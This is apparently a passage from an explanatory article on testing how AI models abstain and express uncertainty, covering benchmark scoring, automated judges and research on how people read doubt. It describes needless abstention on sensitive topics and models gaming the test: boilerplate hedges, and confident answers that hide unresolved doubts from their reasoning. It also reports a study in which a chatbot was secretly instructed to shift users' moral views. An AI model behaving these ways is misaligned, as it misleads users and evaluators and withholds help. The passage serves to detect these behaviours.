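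The second mark does separate A from B. A gave a useful reply of the right kind to 66% of the uncertain questions, and B to 6%. The developer could also score the questions in pairs, passing a pair only if the assistant gives a useful reply to the uncertain question and answers its twin. A would pass at least 112 of the 200 pairs, even if all 20 of its needless abstentions spoiled pairs it would otherwise have passed, provided it answered the other twins correctly. B could pass at most 12.

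B's 80% also combines very different results. B abstained on 117 of the 120 forecasts, disputed questions and moral questions, but on only 12 of the 40 underspecified ones. It answered the other 28 without asking for the missing detail, which is dangerous if, for example, a question asks for a dog's medication dose without giving its weight.

B would have higher recall than A if the test had a different mix of uncertain questions. If 120 of the 200 were forecasts and 20 were of each other kind, B's recall would be 90% and A's 82.5%, assuming both abstained on each kind at the same rates as before. Precision also depends on the share of all questions that are uncertain. An assistant that abstained on everything would have a precision of 50% on this test, but 90% on a test where nine questions in ten were uncertain.

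The scores for each kind of question are less precise than the totals. With 40 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the difference between A's 32 on disputed questions and 28 on moral ones could be due to chance. A developer who wants to compare kinds closely needs several hundred questions for each.

### Checking the automated judge

Reading thousands of replies after every change to a model is tedious, so developers use another model to judge them. *AbstentionBench* uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. On a sample of replies that people had labelled by hand, it judged 88% correctly.

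A judge with a 12% error rate makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose it mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of direct answers. A model that abstains 80% of the time will then appear to abstain 72.8% of the time (0.88 × 80 + 0.12 × 20), and one that abstains 20% of the time will appear to abstain 27.2% of the time. The real gap of 60 points shrinks to about 46, though a developer who knows the error rates can correct for this.

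Uneven errors are worse, because they can reverse a ranking. A stock disclaimer is easier to recognise as an abstention than a specific answer such as "about 30%, unless Thursday's figures are low". If the judge recognised 98% of B's abstentions but only 78% of A's because A's were more specific, it would still average 88%. But B's recall would appear to be about 78% and A's about 62%, when both are really 80%.

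The judge's instructions may also cause errors. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints them, and they include a label for whether the model should abstain. When a reply is borderline, the judge might follow the label, which would raise the model's recall and hide some of its over-abstention. A developer can test for this by showing the judge the same replies with the labels removed or reversed and counting how many verdicts change.

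Judging abstention seems harder than marking factual answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o marked short trivia answers and agreed with human markers 97% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the judge, since GPT-4o is much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B.

The best way to check the judge is to have two people label a few hundred replies from each assistant, covering every kind of question, without knowing which assistant wrote them. The developer can then measure the judge's errors separately for each assistant and each kind of question. For the second mark, the judge should get a narrow question, such as "Does the reply ask how much the dog weighs?", instead of "Is this reply useful?"

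### Signs of gaming

Models trained to do well on a test like this may learn to earn marks without helping anyone. One sign is that a model repeats the same hedge in every reply. To check for this, a developer can cut the sentences that express doubt out of five replies and ask a judge to match them to the five questions. "Nobody has followed these teenagers for long enough" could only belong to one question, but B's disclaimer would fit all five, so the judge would match it correctly about one time in five, by guessing.

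Another sign is that the assistant's neutrality depends on how sensitive the topic is, as it seemed to when Claude Opus 4 declined to take sides on gun control but not on the death penalty. In the scorecard, all 20 of B's needless abstentions were on forecasts, disputed science and morals. A developer could test for this more directly by asking whether recorded crime rose in a city last year and whether bus journeys did. If the city publishes both figures and the assistant hedges only about crime, it is reacting to the sensitivity of the subject.

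A third sign is a firm answer that follows doubt in the model's reasoning. For instance, a model might note in its reasoning that the dog's weight is missing, assume 20 kilograms, and tell the user to give 100 milligrams without mentioning the assumption. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so.

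The developer should count only the doubts that the model raises in its reasoning and never resolves. *AbstentionBench* reports that precision fell when its judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, especially for models like s1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticise their own work. Such a model may raise a doubt and then settle it properly. It would be unwise to penalise the model in training when its answer omits an unresolved doubt, because it might learn to leave the doubt out of its reasoning instead of putting it in the answer.

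### Numbers and words

Even a perfect scorecard would only describe what the assistant writes, not what users understand. Much of the research on how people interpret expressions of doubt is about news reports and official statistics, but it gives some idea of how they might interpret an assistant's.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In one experiment, some participants read only a single estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

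Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure very slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly affected trust in the source, but the verbal warning lowered it by 0.21. Adding only "estimated" or "around" did no harm, but readers didn't seem to notice those words. When a *BBC News* article gave an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, readers saw the figure as slightly less certain but trusted it just as much.

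The comparison is a little unfair because the range puts the true figure within about 5% of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" gives no limit. Readers may have objected to the phrase's vagueness more than to the use of words instead of numbers. Lower trust is also sometimes appropriate, since an uncertain figure deserves less of it.

More worryingly, people noticed doubt without noticing how much there was. Halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed, and neither did changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". Most readers probably didn't know what a normal margin for unemployment would be. An assistant can give them context by saying what the doubt means for a decision, as in "Even at the top of that range, you could afford the repayments."

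*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with 10,519 people and Covid-19 statistics. These findings are relevant to developers, who may worry that an assistant that admits doubt will lose its users' trust.

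Admitting doubt early may even protect trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that a Covid-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had told them. Their trust in the representative fell less if the original message had mentioned uncertainty. An assistant is in a similar position because some of its forecasts will be wrong.

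### Why disagreement goes down badly

Reports of disagreement among experts seem to get a worse reception than other kinds of doubt. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, looked at 68 experiments with 38,947 people and sorted the uncertainty into four types:

- gaps in knowledge
- ranges and probabilities
- disagreement among experts or in the evidence
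- the general possibility that science will change its mind

Most of the harmful effects, such as lower belief in a claim or less trust in its source, came from experiments on disagreement. Gustafson and Rice report that disagreement never had a beneficial effect and that ranges and probabilities never had a harmful one, but their list of studies appears to contain an exception to each finding.

They suggest several reasons. People may dislike conflict more than vagueness, or they may form a view by averaging the experts' opinions. Disagreement is also the only one of the four that provides evidence against the claim, because it implies some informed people reject it. If that is the main reason, readers are responding sensibly when the split is real but are misled when a report exaggerates it.

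*Conflictive Uncertainty* offers some evidence that people dislike conflict itself. Participants read about a medicine and rated the credibility of the sources out of 100. Sources that gave ambiguous information averaged 49, while sources that contradicted each other averaged 38. When the sources were doctors, the averages rose to 62 and 51, but the gap was still 11 points.

The effect is probably smaller than the review suggests. Many of the experiments it covers had few participants, and Gustafson and Rice (2019) had mostly found no effects in a large experiment of their own. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that disagreement lowered people's attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, while ranges and probabilities lowered them by 0.15. Disagreement was therefore no worse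 on this measure, and neither kind of uncertainty affected credibility.

An assistant shouldn't hide a real disagreement among experts to protect anyone's reputation, but it can reduce the damage by starting with what they agree on and explaining why they disagree about the rest. For example, saying "They all accept that heavy users are unhappier, but disagree about which causes which" makes the experts look less incompetent at interpreting their own data.

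### What users think the model knows

Steyvers and colleagues showed people a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The experiments had 301 participants and used three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

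People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. They were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the models had useful information about their own reliability that wasn't reaching readers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When people saw the version that matched the model's own confidence, both gaps narrowed. The questions were harder than most that people ask (the models got only 50–63% right), so everyday overconfidence may be less severe. But the effect of length suggests that training with rubrics that reward thorough answers could also make users trust those answers too much.

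How a model expresses doubt can also change when its knowledge doesn't. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions while the models played roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Although the questions stayed the same, the models switched between expressing doubt in words and in numbers, and how well either matched their accuracy varied greatly. A developer should therefore repeat the test with users who sound deferential, impatient or senior.

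### What moral advice does to people

On moral questions, there is no accuracy for a user's confidence to match. Researchers have instead measured how far a chatbot moves people's judgements.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. Some were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor". The table shows how many then said that pushing him was right.

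| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

Including an argument with the advice made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma are glad of any way out and find reasons afterwards. If so, giving reasons with a verdict won't protect users from undue influence. Opposite advice moved people in opposite directions, so if there is only one right answer, some of them moved the wrong way.

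The study has limits. Every participant received advice, so the study can't show how far either version moved people from the answers they would have given without it. The dilemma is artificial, and few people have a settled view on it. The data are from May 2023, and Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on this case.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied conversations and what happened afterwards. They asked 53 people, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of these cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and others with a chatbot that did not discuss morality.

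When the persuasive chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. People found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people hadn't noticed the persuasion.

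The chatbot may not have caused all of the change in ratings. It always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift the same way when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation, but the stability of the neutral cases is weak evidence against it because those ratings started near the middle of the scale. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, though the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation.

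Neither study tested a chatbot that expressed doubt. A developer could do so by giving different groups of users a flat verdict, a hesitant one, a conditional one, a summary of positions or only questions, and measuring their views before and afterwards. The developer could also test whether users can give the best reason on the other side, and whether a weak argument changes their views as much as a strong one. These tests would be more informative than checking whether views stayed the same, because a good argument ought to change people's views.

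### When accurate wording misleads

Users can misread even the most accurate wording. Suppose the 80-year-old father has a 10% chance of a serious complication and the assistant tells his family that one is "possible". That is true, but Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the word to mean a higher chance when the outcome is more serious, so a frightened family may think the risk is much higher than 10%.

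Numbers avoid that mistake, but "10%" may sound like the result of a calculation when it is a rough judgement, and some users find percentages hard to interpret. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares percentages, labels and ordinary language as ways for chatbots to show confidence. It notes that numbers can improve people's decisions but can also be hard to act on.

One solution is to choose words by how people understand them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists 115 expressions, each with a probability averaged from about 336 people's ratings. An assistant needs a list like this because, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found, language models take such words to mean higher probabilities than people do. If a model uses "likely" for 80% and its users take the word to mean 70%, they will think the model is less sure than it is.

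The average can still hide large errors. Suppose an assistant says "likely" to mean 70%, and five readers take it as 55%, 60%, 75%, 80% and 90%. Their average is 72%, only 2 points too high, but each reader is off by 12 points on average. No choice of word can fix this, because the readers disagree with each other.

Ulmer and colleagues propose that assistants should express doubt more like people do, which they call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". They assume that people will treat a chatbot somewhat like a person anyway, and they want to reduce the resulting misunderstandings, not make assistants seem more human. An assistant would use expressions of doubt consistently, adapt them to the user and explain why it is unsure. They also point out that a vague word can be honest when the speaker's own estimate is vague.

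Consistency and explanations are good ideas. Adapting to the user is riskier, because an assistant that learns which wording each person responds to could also learn to persuade them. It should adapt only the form of an answer, such as by replacing "10%" with "one patient in ten" for someone who dislikes percentages. Two members of a family should never end up with different estimates of the same risk because of what the assistant has learned about them.

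When users misread a probability, the assistant should still give its actual estimate and change only the words around it. If users tend to hear 10% as 20%, for example, saying 5% to compensate would mislead everyone who reads numbers correctly, and nobody could score the assistant's forecasts afterwards.

For most risks and forecasts, the best compromise is a round number with a short explanation, such as "About one in ten patients like him has a serious complication, so it probably won't happen, but it's common enough to plan for." The number limits how much readers can misinterpret the estimate, and the explanation helps them decide what to do with it. Ulmer and colleagues note that people usually take round numbers as approximate, so "about one in ten" implies less precision than "9.7%".

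Good wording isn't enough in a long answer, because users still have to work out which of the doubtful parts matter to their task and what to do about them (*U-Lens*, 2026). An assistant answering the family could say near the top that evidence about walking after age 80 is missing, suggest a question for the surgeon, and leave out its doubts about the exact length of the hospital stay.

A developer can choose between wordings by testing whether readers understand what the assistant meant. This needs no answer key, even for moral questions, because the developer only has to compare what readers understood with what the assistant meant. The developer could ask people who read the answer about the operation what chance of a complication it gave and whether the assistant had found good evidence about walking. Those who read the answer about meat could be asked which way it leaned, how firmly,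 and what would change the assistant's mind. If most readers wrongly think it said that morality is a matter of taste, the developer should rewrite the answer, even if every sentence in it was accurate.
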